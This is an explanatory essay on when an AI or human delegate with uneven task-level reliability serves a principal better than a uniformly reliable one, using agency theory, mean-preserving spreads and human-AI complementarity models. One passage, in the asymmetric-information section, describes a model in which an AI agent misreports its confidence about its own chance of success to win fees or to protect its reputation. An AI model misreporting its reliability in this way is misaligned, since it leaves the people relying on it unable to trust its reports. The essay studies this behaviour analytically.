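# When a delegate with variable performance is better than a uniformly reliable one

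## The question, the parties and what each of them knows

To delegate is to let someone else decide on your behalf. Suppose the owner of a small trading firm can hire one of two assistants. The first is adequate at the whole job, which consists of letters to suppliers, travel, invoices and contracts. The second is brilliant at letters and travel but bad at invoices and contracts. Over a month, they get about the same share of the work right. If the owner plans to hand over the whole job and never check it, she will judge them mainly by that share. If she can instead give the second assistant only the letters and travel and do the rest herself, she may get the brilliant work and avoid most of the errors. To do this, she has to know which tasks the second assistant does well, and be able to handle the invoices and contracts without too much trouble.

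People who choose AI systems face the same problem. In 2025 leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks (AAP, 2026, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). Such systems are usually called "jagged", a term the economist Gans (2026, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*) traces to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Newer models are jagged in subtler ways. The entrepreneurship professor Mollick (2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*) had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the scholarship but thought the first version was joyless, and he attributes the remaining gaps more to taste and judgment than to simple mistakes.

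### Principal, delegate and fallback

Economists call the party who owns a decision the principal. In *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), Ross described an agency relationship as one in which an agent acts for a principal "in a particular domain of decision problems". The principal, a person or an organisation, chooses whether to hand over the decision. The delegate is the person or AI system that decides once the principal has handed over a task. "Delegate" is clearer than "agent", which now also means a kind of AI system.

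*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that the delegate acts without the human reviewing its choice. An adviser, by contrast, makes a suggestion that the principal reads before she decides. Many real arrangements fall in between, as when a driver lets the car steer but watches the road. A principal in that position is also an overseer, and she can step in if she is paying attention.

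The fallback is what the principal gets on a task without the delegate, usually by deciding herself, net of her effort. Economic models define it differently. Gans sets its value at zero and measures the AI against that. In *Confidence and Organizations* (2026), a principal who keeps the decision acts only on what she knew beforehand, so her fallback is poor if she knew little. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) gives her a better one. Its example is a software engineer who can always build a feature correctly herself, or can pay an AI agent that may fail. The agent's fee is less than her own effort is worth to her.

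A completed task is worth *r*, doing it takes the engineer effort *e*, and the delegate's fee is *c*. Doing the work herself yields *r* − *e*. Delegating yields *r* times the delegate's chance of success, minus *c*. She therefore gains by delegating when that chance exceeds 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*. If *r* is 100, *e* is 30 and *c* is 10, the threshold is 80%. So although the engineer never fails, she should still delegate a task on which the delegate succeeds 90% of the time. The threshold usually varies by task, because most principals are better at some tasks than others.

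Task-level reliability is how well a delegate does on a particular kind of task. A delegate is uneven if its task-level reliability varies widely between kinds of task, and uniform if it is about the same on all of them. A fair comparison between the two holds average reliability fixed, because otherwise it is easy to credit unevenness with the benefits of a higher average. When reliability becomes more dispersed across tasks but its average stays the same, economists call the change a mean-preserving spread. Replacing the adequate assistant with the brilliant but patchy one is such a change, as long as both get the same share of the work right.

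Blind use means handing over all tasks or none, knowing only the delegate's average reliability. This can be reasonable. Gans has in mind software subscriptions, company policies of using a tool by default, and work where checking each task is too burdensome. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) notes that people typically commit to an AI system before the particular problems arise. It adds that a capable delegate may run into different problems from those the principal would have met, in which case the principal has to weigh two mixes of tasks as well as two levels of performance.

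Selective use means handing over only the tasks on which the principal expects the delegate to beat the fallback. She can be wrong in either direction. Over-reliance is accepting the delegate's decision where the fallback would have been better. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people rely on machines, describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. The review also mentions paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits, a failure that researchers call disuse.

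A human and an AI show complementarity when they do better together than either would alone. If a doctor improves with an AI system's help but still does worse than the system would by itself, the pair does not show complementarity.

### Three senses of "variable"

A delegate's performance can vary between tasks, as when the assistant is good at letters and bad at invoices. It can also vary over time on the same task, as when the assistant gets an invoice right on Monday and an identical one wrong on Thursday. Or quality can vary between candidates, and the principal does not know how good each one is when she hires. The question of when an uneven delegate is better than a uniform one is about variation between tasks. The three kinds of variation are easy to confuse, partly because average scores do not distinguish them.

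Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make this point about AI agents. Two agents may have the same accuracy although one fails on the same identifiable tasks each time and the other fails anywhere. To separate them, a tester has to run each task more than once. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, do so and split the variance of the results into a part between tasks, σ<sub>b</sub>², and a part within tasks, σ<sub>w</sub>². They then report the share that lies between tasks, a statistic known as the intraclass correlation:

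ICC = σ<sub>b</sub>² / (σ<sub>b</sub>² + σ<sub>w</sub>²)

A delegate that succeeds at every attempt on six tasks in ten and never on the other four has a ratio of 1, because all its variance lies between tasks. A delegate with a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task also scores 60%, but its ratio is 0. The ratio also depends on the choice of tasks, because a delegate's success rate varies little across equally hard tasks.

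Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, use the same split on five runs of each task and add a more practical figure, the chance of passing a task *k* times in a row. This is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *p* is the chance of passing once. If *p* is 80%, five straight passes happen only about one time in three. A principal can do little about this kind of variation by sorting her work, since nothing about the invoice marks it as a Thursday invoice. Performance can also vary over time in longer good and bad spells, and experimenters have studied whether such changes keep an overseer attentive.

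Lee and See draw a parallel distinction in how people trust machines. Trust has functional specificity when it reflects what a particular function or mode of the machine can do, and temporal specificity when it reflects moment-to-moment changes in the machine's performance. A person's trust may have either kind of specificity without the other.

"Jagged" is used in at least two senses. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) calls an AI jagged when its skill on each task is a random draw from a fixed distribution. The tasks are comparable with one another, so a user has no pattern to learn and bases her delegation rule on the expected loss. Gans uses the word for a fixed pattern of strengths and weaknesses that a user could in principle learn.

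The economics of hiring studies uncertainty about candidates. In Edward Lazear's *Hiring Risky Workers* (1998), firms hire workers of unknown quality, see how they perform, then keep the good ones and dismiss the bad. Those firms choose between people, whereas the trading firm's owner has one assistant throughout and chooses between tasks. Gans draws much the same distinction between buyers who do not know which product is good, whom economists have long studied, and users of a language model, who do not know where a single product is good.

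### What the principal may know about each task

How selective a principal can be depends on what she can tell about a task before she delegates it. Her knowledge can range from the delegate's average performance alone to its exact performance on every task.

At the lowest level of knowledge, she knows only the delegate's average performance, from a source such as a benchmark score, a former employer's reference or a colleague's general impression. However uneven the delegate's performance is, she can't act on the variation, so her only option is blind use. Gans calls this condition opacity.

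At the next level of knowledge, the principal knows the delegate's average performance within broad categories. A category is a set of tasks that she cannot tell apart and so must treat alike. Greenwood and colleagues describe each situation by a list of yes-or-no features, only some of which the principal sees. If there are four features and she sees two, the sixteen possible situations fall into four categories of four. She compares the delegate's expected performance across a task's category with her own, then either delegates the task or does it herself. In their example of an AI agent that books flights, a user might let the agent book her personal travel but never her business trips, where the right booking depends heavily on her employer's guidelines and her itinerary.

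Tasks in the same category can differ in ways the principal doesn't know about. For example, the user of a semi-autonomous car may know that it copes well on a certain kind of road but not that a hidden driveway ahead tends to cause accidents. Because she makes one decision for the whole category, even a careful principal can delegate some tasks that she would have done better, or keep some that the delegate would have done better. Greenwood and colleagues also assume that she knows who is better in each category, perhaps from past experience or from other users, which is a lot to assume when the tool is new.

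Higher up the ladder, she receives a noisy signal for each task, such as a confidence score, a list of the documents an AI system drew on, or a colleague's hesitation before he says yes. In Gans's version, the signal equals the AI's true expected error on the task plus random noise, and the user delegates when her best estimate of the error, given the signal, is low enough. The top and bottom of the ladder are the extremes of this case, since she approaches exact knowledge of the error as the noise shrinks towards zero and is left with only the average as it grows without limit.

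Much of the literature on such signals concerns calibration, the match between reported confidence and the actual chance of success. A calibrated delegate succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Calibration alone does not make a signal useful. A delegate that reports 60% on every task and succeeds on 60% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the principal tell which tasks it is more likely to get right. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher on the successes than on the failures. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do, and "resolution" for how finely that trust separates different levels of capability.

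In the best-informed case, the principal knows the delegate's exact reliability on each task. Gans calls her a perfectly calibrated user, though this is a stronger condition than calibration in the ordinary sense. She knows how large an error to expect but not whether a given answer is right, and a task with excellent odds can still go wrong. Nobody in practice has quite this much information, but the case is a useful benchmark for what better information could be worth.

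### Two kinds of asymmetric information

The ladder describes only the principal's side. Ross remarked that a principal may use an agent because the agent has better or finer information. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, sorted the resulting problems into two types. In hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does. For example, a patient cannot check whether her physician is as diligent as he could be. In hidden information, the agent has observed something the principal has not, so the principal may see exactly what the agent does and still not know whether it was right.

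With an uneven delegate, the simpler asymmetry is that the principal does not know where the delegate is good, and the delegate may not know either. When Mollick complained about the Auden course, the model fixed each problem within minutes, but it had not found any of them on its own. Nobody is hiding anything in such a case, and the principal can find out where the delegate is good by testing it, keeping records and learning from people who have used it before.

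The problem changes when the delegate has information about its own reliability and may not report it truthfully. A junior lawyer, for example, may know that he is shaky on tax and not tell his employer. Arghal and colleagues build their model around this situation. The agent privately observes its true chance of success on each task and then reports high or low confidence. It earns its fee whenever the user delegates, whether or not the work succeeds, so it has a motive to exaggerate. It can also have a motive to understate, because the user sees how well it did only if she delegates the task. An agent that expects to fail can therefore protect its reputation by getting itself turned down. More testing helps less here, because the agent holds the best evidence about the next task and has an interest in what the user believes.

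The agent may also have private information about the options. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025), an annotated reading list, describes a problem in which the agent sees what each option is worth and proposes one, while the principal knows only the distribution from which those values come. The difficulty arises because the agent, who may be perfectly competent, prefers a different option from the one the principal would choose.

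### Fields and kinds of evidence

Economists of organisations have studied delegation longest, and they have worried mainly about conflicting aims. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises their view that delegation saves the principal's attention but becomes risky when objectives diverge and behaviour is hard to monitor. It also cites Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. Uneven performance is a separate problem that remains even when the delegate wants exactly what the principal wants, since a devoted assistant may still handle the invoices badly.

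Machine learning researchers measure where models fail, try to make reported confidence trustworthy, and ask, as Greenwood and colleagues do, how to design a system for people who will delegate only part of their work. Human factors is the study of how people work with machines, and its researchers were examining autopilots and control rooms decades before the current AI systems existed. They ask what operators actually do, which may be quite different from what a rational principal would do.

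These researchers rely on different kinds of evidence. A theorist can prove that one delegate must beat another under stated assumptions, and can find out which assumption the result depends on. Gans, for instance, places tasks along a line and the AI's knowledge at random points on it, so that expected error is small near a point and large in the middle of a gap. Other methods are needed to find out how closely anyone's actual work resembles that line. An experimenter can hold a delegate's average fixed, change only the pattern of its errors, and watch how people respond, though the participants will often be new to the tool and have little to lose by misjudging it. Field researchers observe people doing their own jobs, such as the customer-support staff and management consultants in two studies that Gans cites. But when an organisation brings in a new delegate, average performance usually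 changes too, so it is hard to say afterwards how much of any gain or loss came from the unevenness.

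## Theory: the gain from choosing task by task

Suppose the owner of the trading firm gets 75% of every kind of task right when she does the work herself. The first assistant gets 80% of every kind right. The second gets 98% right on letters and travel and 58% right on invoices and contracts. Each pair makes up half of the work, so his average is 78%. If the owner has to delegate all of the work or none of it, she should hire the first assistant and get 80%. If she can give the second assistant the letters and travel and keep the rest, she gets 98% on one half of the work and her own 75% on the other, or 86.5% overall.

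Sorting the work doesn't help her with the first assistant, because he is better than she is at every task. She would hand him all of them however much she knew about each.

### Why a spread helps

Let *q* be the delegate's reliability on a task, *b* the principal's fallback, and E the average over all tasks. With blind use, she compares the delegate's average reliability with her fallback and takes the larger, which gives her max(E[*q*], *b*). With selective use and full information, she takes the larger of *q* and *b* on each task, which gives her an average of E[max(*q*, *b*)]. Selective use can't do worse, because max(*q*, *b*) is at least *q* and at least *b* on every task, so its average is at least E[*q*] and at least *b*.

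To isolate the effect of unevenness, we can vary the first assistant's performance while keeping his average at 80%, so that he gets 80 + *d* on half the tasks and 80 − *d* on the rest. Until *d* passes 5, he matches or beats the owner's 75% on every task, so she delegates everything and overall accuracy stays at 80%. Once *d* passes 5, she does the weaker half herself. She then gains from his improvement on the stronger half without suffering from his decline on the weaker one, and her overall accuracy is 77.5 + *d*/2. At *d* = 20 it is 87.5%. With the second assistant it is only 86.5%, because his average is two points lower and she uses him for half the work.

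A function is convex if it bends upwards, so that the average of its values at two points is never below its value at the midpoint. As *q* rises, max(*q*, *b*) stays flat at *b* until *q* reaches *b*, then rises one for one with *q*. It is therefore convex, with a kink at *b*, so a mean-preserving spread never lowers E[max(*q*, *b*)]. The spread raises it only if it leaves tasks on both sides of *b*. A delegate who ranges from 76% to 84% gets all the owner's work and one who ranges from 50% to 70% gets none, so the range doesn't matter in either case. A change on one side of the kink doesn't help either, so the owner would be no better off if the second assistant got 99% on letters and 97% on travel instead of 98% on both.

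The general result comes from the economics of risk. In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) asked when one uncertain quantity is "more variable" than another with the same mean. They proved that three intuitive tests are equivalent: whether adding noise to the other quantity could produce it, whether it has more weight in the tails, and whether every risk-averse person likes it less. A risk-averse person has a concave payoff, which bends downwards. It follows that everyone with a convex payoff, which bends upwards, likes the more variable quantity at least as much. A principal who can choose task by task whether to use the delegate has a convex payoff, even if she dislikes risk in general, because she can avoid using the delegate on tasks it would do badly.

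Their proof also supplies a formula for the gain. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of tasks on which the delegate's reliability is at most *x* before the spread, and *G*(*x*) the same share afterwards. The principal's gain from the spread is then

*T*(*b*) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*b*</sup> [*G*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)] d*x*.

Rothschild and Stiglitz show that a change is a mean-preserving spread, or a series of them, exactly when *T* is never negative and returns to zero at the top of the scale. For delegation, this means that a principal who can sort tasks perfectly is never worse off after the spread, whatever her fallback.

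Higher variance alone does not guarantee a larger gain, as they also point out. Suppose a third assistant gets 86% right on nine-tenths of the work and 6% on the remaining tenth. His average is 78%, like the second assistant's, but his standard deviation is larger, at 24 points against 20. If the owner gives each assistant only the tasks he does better than she does, she gets 84.9% right with the third and 86.5% with the second. If her own accuracy were 40%, she would do better with the third, getting 81.4% against 78%. Neither assistant's performance is a mean-preserving spread of the other's, so the better choice depends on the owner's own accuracy.

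The comparison with the first assistant also depends on the owner's own accuracy. With perfect sorting, the second assistant is the better choice if she is right between 62% and 98% of the time. His lead is largest, at nine points, when she is right 80% of the time, which makes her as accurate as the first assistant. If she is right only 60% of the time, she gets 79% accuracy with the second assistant and 80% with the first, because taking back the invoices no longer helps her much.

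### Sorting errors and the principal's own effort

Now suppose that the owner judges the kind of task correctly only some of the time. She may not know, for instance, that a letter contains a contractual commitment until she has read it closely. Let *s* be the share of tasks that she sorts correctly, the same for both kinds. When she sorts a strong task correctly, the second assistant does it at 98%, and when she gets it wrong she does it herself at 75%. On a weak task, sorting correctly yields her own 75% and a mistake yields his 58%. Her overall accuracy, in per cent, is

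½[98*s* + 75(1 − *s*)] + ½[75*s* + 58(1 − *s*)] = 66.5 + 20*s*.

This exceeds the first assistant's 80% when *s* is above 67.5%. That is a fairly modest standard, since a coin toss achieves 50%, but experiments are needed to show whether people meet it. If she sorts correctly between 57.5% and 67.5% of the time, she does better by sorting the second assistant's work than by giving him all of it, but she would do better still with the first assistant. Below 57.5%, she would do better to give the second assistant everything and accept 78%.

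She loses 23 points if she keeps a strong task and 17 if she delegates a weak one. If she recognises every strong task, she needs to recognise only about 24% of the weak ones to beat the first assistant. If she recognises every weak task, she needs to recognise about 43% of the strong ones. She should therefore lean towards delegating a task when she can't tell which kind it is.

The 75% leaves out her effort. Suppose that doing a task herself is as bad for her as losing *c* percentage points of accuracy on it, so that her fallback is 75 − *c*. With perfect sorting she does half of the tasks, and her net result is 86.5 − *c*/2. The second assistant is the better choice as long as *c* is below 13 points. Between 13 and 17 points, the owner would still rather do the invoices than leave them to him, but she would be better off with the first assistant, who does all the work. Above 17 points,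 she would let the second assistant do everything, including the tasks he does badly.

Each point of effort raises the share of tasks she must sort correctly by 2.5 percentage points, so when *c* is 4 she must sort 77.5% of them correctly. Sorting may also take time. If she had to inspect every task before assigning it, perfect inspection would be worth at most 6.5 points a task minus half of *c*, compared with hiring the first assistant and inspecting nothing.

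### What a noisy signal is worth

When the principal has only a noisy signal, such as a confidence score or a glance at the subject line, she must rely on the delegate's expected reliability given that signal, *m* = E[*q* | signal]. She delegates when *m* exceeds *b*, and averaged over all tasks she gets E[max(*m*, *b*)]. This is the earlier formula with *m* in place of *q*, so her gain depends on the spread of *m*. The delegate's variability helps her only to the extent that the signal reveals it.

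In the example, a signal that is right 90% of the time divides the work into two piles. The second assistant would get 94% right on the pile that looks strong and 62% on the pile that looks weak, because each contains some tasks of the other kind. If the signal is right 67.5% of the time, those rates become 85% and 71%, and the owner does exactly as well as she would with the first assistant. If it is right 57.5% of the time, they become 81% and 75%. The assistant is then as good as she is even on the weaker pile, so she has no reason to do that pile herself. A signal that is right 55% of the time carries some information about the tasks but is no use to her, because it would never change a sensible decision. If she followed it, she would get 77.5%, half a point less than if she ignored it.

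Noise in the principal's signal never increases the gain from choosing task by task, because expected reliability has the same mean as true reliability and is never more spread out. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* states that some signal generates a given distribution of expected values if and only if the true distribution is a mean-preserving spread of it. This follows from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion*, characterise the possible distributions by combining Blackwell's theorem with Rothschild and Stiglitz's integrals. A principal who reads her signal correctly therefore does at least as well as she would with blind use, and at most as well as she would with perfect sorting.

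Better information and a more uneven delegate are thus partial substitutes. A signal that is right 67.5% of the time makes the 98/58 assistant worth the same to the owner as one known to be 85% reliable on half the tasks and 71% on the others. Blackwell's theorem also covers improvements in the signal. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that a more informative signal produces more dispersed beliefs, and that every decision maker who updates by Bayes's rule can do at least as well with it. This guarantee does not cover people who misread their signals, like the owner who obeys the 55% signal.

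### When the principal is uneven too

The analysis so far assumes that the owner is equally accurate on every task. If her accuracy varies, *b* differs from task to task, and choosing task by task gives her E[*b*] + E[max(*q* − *b*, 0)]. The gain then depends on the distribution of *q* − *b*, the difference between the delegate's accuracy and her own.

Suppose everyone's average stays the same, hers at 75%, but she now gets 98% of letters and travel right and 52% of invoices and contracts. The second assistant has the same strengths, so the best she can do with him is 78%. With the first assistant, she keeps the letters and travel, gives him the invoices and contracts, and gets 89%. If her scores are swapped, she still gets 89% with the first assistant but 98% with the second, because for each task one of them gets 98% right.

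*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) models this situation without requiring the human to choose perfectly, or even to choose one party outright. In its illustration, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 with the help of an algorithm. The model counts losses, so lower is better. Doctors alone are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. The patients fall into types, which neither the doctor nor the algorithm has to be able to recognise. On type *i*, which makes up a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of patients, the human's loss is *h<sub>i</sub>* and the algorithm's is *a<sub>i</sub>*. Their averages over all types are *H* and *A*.

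Donahue and colleagues make two assumptions about what happens when the doctor uses the algorithm. The combined loss on a type depends only on the two separate losses, and it lies somewhere between them. They can then write it as a weighted average,

*c<sub>i</sub>* = (1 − *w<sub>i</sub>*)*a<sub>i</sub>* + *w<sub>i</sub>h<sub>i</sub>*,

where *w<sub>i</sub>*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the human. Selective use with perfect information is the special case in which the weight is 1 where the human is better and 0 elsewhere. Intermediate weights can stand for a doctor who moves part of the way towards the algorithm's answer, or for one who follows it on some patients of a type and overrules it on others. The owner who sorts a share *s* of her tasks correctly also fits the model, with a weight of 1 − *s* on herself for the strong tasks and *s* for the weak ones.

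The combined system shows complementarity if its average loss is below both *H* and *A*. Donahue and colleagues prove that this is impossible in several cases. In one, both parties' losses are constant across types, so the combined loss is also constant and lies between *H* and *A*. In another, one party is at least as good as the other on every type, so any weight on the weaker party can only do harm. This second case describes the owner and the first assistant. The assistant may well be worth hiring, but the two together cannot do better than the assistant alone.

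Complementarity is also impossible if the weight on the human is constant. A doctor who gives her own view half the weight on every patient has an average loss of 0.625, midway between the two separate averages of 0.75 and 0.5, however uneven she and the algorithm are. As with blind use, treating all cases alike yields only the averages. Donahue and colleagues prove the more general result that no rule with a combined loss convex in the two losses can achieve complementarity. Convexity is a drawback here because performance is measured in losses. The ideal rule takes the smaller loss each time, and the minimum is a concave function.

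### How much spread is enough

With two types of patient, Donahue and colleagues derive a condition for complementarity. Let *p* be the share of type 1, and let δ<sub>*a*</sub> and δ<sub>*h*</sub> be the amounts by which the algorithm's and the human's losses on that type exceed their averages. If the algorithm is better on average, the pair achieves complementarity when

(*H* − *A*) · [*w*<sub>1</sub> + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*w*<sub>2</sub>] / |*w*<sub>2</sub> − *w*<sub>1</sub>| < |δ<sub>*a*</sub> − δ<sub>*h*</sub>|.

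The right-hand side measures how differently the two parties' losses are spread. The required difference grows with the algorithm's average lead and shrinks as the human varies her reliance more between the types. The human must also give herself more weight on the type where she is better, a condition that the inequality doesn't show because it uses absolute values.

Three scenarios illustrate why. In each, the two types are equally common and the average losses are 0.75 for doctors and 0.5 for the algorithm. In Scenario 1, the doctor's losses are 1 on type 1 and 0.5 on type 2, and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65. The doctor gives herself a weight of 0.9 on type 1, where she is worse than the algorithm, and 0.1 on type 2, where she is better. The numbers satisfy the inequality, but the combined loss is 0.79, higher than either party's alone. In Scenario 2, the separate losses are the same,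 but the doctor's weights are 0.25 and 0.75, so she relies on herself more where she is better. The combined loss falls to 0.53, which is lower than the doctor's but still slightly higher than the algorithm's.

Scenario 3 keeps those weights and both average losses but makes the losses more variable. The doctor now has losses of 1.15 and 0.35, and the algorithm has losses of 0.2 and 0.8. The combined loss is 0.45, so the pair achieves complementarity.

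For any number of types, Donahue and colleagues give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient:

(*H* − *A*) · E[*w*] < Cov(*w*, δ<sub>*a*</sub> − δ<sub>*h*</sub>).

The left-hand side is what the pair loses on average by giving any weight to the party that is worse on average. The covariance on the right is large when the human relies on herself mostly where the algorithm is doing badly compared with her. The right side minus the left equals the pair's improvement over the algorithm alone. In Scenario 2, the left side is 0.125 and the covariance is 0.1, so the pair does 0.025 worse than the algorithm. In Scenario 3, the covariance rises to 0.175 and the pair does 0.05 better. With the second assistant and perfect sorting, the same calculation gives the owner a gain of 8.5 percentage points over his 78%.

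Donahue and colleagues conclude that complementarity is easier to achieve when losses vary widely. But the doctor's and the algorithm's losses both vary more in Scenario 3 than in Scenario 2, so comparing the scenarios does not show what an uneven algorithm contributes by itself. In the rows below, only the algorithm's losses change. The doctor's losses stay at 1 and 0.5, the weights at 0.25 and 0.75, and the algorithm's average loss at 0.5.

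| Algorithm's loss on types 1 and 2 | Combined loss with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 on the doctor | Combined loss if the better party always decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Spreading the algorithm's losses helps, but less than the published scenarios suggest. Half of the improvement between Scenarios 2 and 3 comes from this spread, and the other half comes from the doctor's unevenness. The combined loss falls below the algorithm's only in the third row, by just over 0.01. A doctor who always left the decision to the better party would gain far more from the same algorithm.

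### Where the strengths lie

In the last row of the table, the algorithm is as uneven as in the row above, but it is now stronger on the same type of patient as the doctor. It beats her on both types, so complementarity is impossible. She can at best match it, by leaving every decision to it. With the weights she actually uses, she does worse than with the uniform algorithm in the first row. A principal who chooses a delegate for its strengths should therefore check that they lie where her own performance is low.

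The two parties don't have to be good at opposite things. Donahue and colleagues give an example in which both find the same type harder, as they might with blurred images. The doctor's loss is 1.48 on the harder type and 0.02 on the easier one, the algorithm's losses are 0.53 and 0.47, and the combined loss is again 0.45. Difficulty affects the doctor so much more than the algorithm that the algorithm is clearly better on the harder type and the doctor on the easier one.

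Their model assumes that the pair never beats the better party on any single type of case, which leaves out one possible benefit. If one forecaster guesses too high and another too low, the average of their guesses can be closer to the truth than either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a person who combines her own estimate with an AI's in this way but doesn't know how good the AI is. She can easily compare many of its forecasts with her own, but finding out the truth may require an expensive experiment. So she looks for a rule that, on average, does at least as well as ignoring the AI for every quality of AI she considers possible, and better for at least one.

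If she knew the AI's quality, she could benefit whenever its estimate contained anything that hers did not already imply. Without that knowledge, she has a safe way of giving the AI's estimate some positive weight only if

γ < δ · Var(φ<sub>*H*</sub> | θ) / Var(φ<sub>*H*</sub>).

Here θ is the truth and φ<sub>*H*</sub> is her estimate. In the worst case she allows for, the covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth is as low as δ, and the covariance between the AI's errors and her own is as high as γ. The fraction is the share of the variance in her estimates that is noise. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive δ is enough. If they are positively correlated, the AI has to be better or the human worse, which Byun and Wilder describe as a move towards automation instead of complementarity.

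They then measured the correlation between human and AI errors for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. It was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events for which they had 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.22 on forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation to 0.50 on ForecastBench and to −0.34 on the survey experiments, the only case in which changing the prompt made it negative. Even there, the mean squared error of the combined forecast was only about 6% lower than that of the best forecast based on the human estimates alone.

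These are correlations between errors on individual questions, so they don't contradict Donahue and colleagues' example of blurred images, in which average losses rise and fall together across types. But they suggest that a principal should not assume an AI's mistakes will differ from her own.

### Who gets the benefit

When the tasks are people's cases, a choice that raises the principal's average can leave some of those people worse off. With the first assistant, every case has an 80% chance of coming out right. With the second assistant and perfect sorting, half of the cases have a 98% chance and the other half 75%. The average is higher, but anyone whose case falls in the weaker half would have been better off with the first assistant. If the halves correspond to groups of patients, or to speakers of different languages, the principal may have reason to prefer the lower average.

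Donahue and colleagues also compare the pair with the human working alone. They prove that if the pair achieves complementarity, at least one type of case does no better than it would with the unaided human. For every type to improve, the algorithm would have to be better than the human on all of them, which is one of the situations where complementarity is impossible. Under perfect sorting, the human keeps the cases on which she is better, and the people in those cases do as well as they would with her alone. Under imperfect reliance, they can do worse. In Scenario 3, the loss for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the doctor and the algorithm together.

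The gap between types may still narrow. In the same scenario, the gap is 0.8 for the doctor alone, 0.6 for the algorithm and only 0.02 for the pair, because each party compensates for the other's weakness. But Donahue and colleagues construct a case with three types in which the gap grows slightly, from 0.80 for the human and 0.83 for the algorithm to 0.84 for the pair, even though the pair has the lowest average loss. They show that the pair's gap can't exceed the larger of the two separate gaps if one party does at least as well as the other on the type where the pair does worst, and the other party does at least as well on the type where the pair does best. An organisation that knows both parties' losses on those two types can check this condition before it introduces the algorithm.

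### The option to dismiss

Variability is valuable to someone who can refuse the bad outcomes, an idea familiar in finance before economists applied it to work. The holder of an option to buy a share profits if the price rises sharply and can let the option lapse if it falls, so wider price swings make the option more valuable. Lazear's *Hiring Risky Workers* applies the argument to employers, whose option is the right to dismiss a recruit. Gans finds the same kind of option value for a user who decides, task by task, whether to pay for extra reasoning by an AI.

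In an example from the textbook chapter *Sorting & Investing in Employees*, an investment bank can hire Gupta, who will reliably produce £200,000 a year, or Svensen, who is equally likely to produce £500,000 a year or to lose £100,000 a year. They have the same expected output and the same £100,000 salary. Over ten years, the bank earns £1 million from Gupta. If Svensen is a star, it earns £4 million from her. If she is a disaster, it finds out after one year, having lost £200,000, and dismisses her. Her expected value is therefore £1.9 million. If the bank had to keep her for all ten years, her expected value would be £1 million, the same as Gupta's, so the difference comes from the right to dismiss her.

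This is the same mathematics as E[max(*q*, *b*)], with dismissal as the fallback. Several of the chapter's qualifications apply here too. High firing costs reduce the value of a risky recruit, just as the owner's effort reduces the value of taking invoices back. Slow evaluation also makes a risky recruit less valuable, and Svensen would have no advantage if the bank needed ten years to judge her. According to the chapter, managers often reject its advice, perhaps because they expect blame for a bad hire. A manager who is held responsible for a delegate's worst mistakes may likewise choose a uniform delegate when an uneven one would be better for the organisation.

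Lazear's argument in *Hiring Risky Workers* also requires the first employer to have some advantage over its rivals, such as private information, and part of the risk to be specific to the firm. Otherwise, other banks that can see Svensen is a star will bid up her salary until her employer has nothing left to gain. This requirement matters less for tasks. Bollinger and Hotchkiss (2003), in *The Upside Potential of Hiring Risky Workers*, tested the theory on the salaries of American baseball players from 1987 to 1993. Among players whose contracts tied them to one team, those whose performance was one standard deviation more variable than average earned 7% more at the same level of performance. Among players who could negotiate with any team, the premium was not statistically significant.

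That pattern fits the theory, although the measure of risk is variation in a player's own results, which doesn't separate good and bad seasons from uncertainty about his talent. Other evidence fits the theory less well. A follow-up paper, also called *Hiring Risky Workers* (Burgess, Lane and Stevens, 1998), tested the related prediction that firms with short horizons hire only safe workers and so have lower turnover. Turnover was higher in growing industries, as predicted, but lower where establishments were older on average.

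The owner's gain comes from dividing the work, so it doesn't depend on outbidding rivals for a star she has discovered, though a brilliant letter writer might also ask for a raise. The more important difference is that Lazear's employer needs only one verdict on each person, which can then guide decisions for years, whereas the owner needs a verdict on each kind of task. When the same kinds of task recur and she can see which results were wrong, she can imitate Lazear's employer by giving the assistant a trial period on each kind. In the example, she could give the second assistant everything for a month, with accuracy two percentage points lower than if she had hired the first, and then take back the invoices and contracts. From the second month on, her accuracy would be 6.5 points higher than with the first assistant, not counting her own effort.

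## Theory: when uniform reliability is worth more

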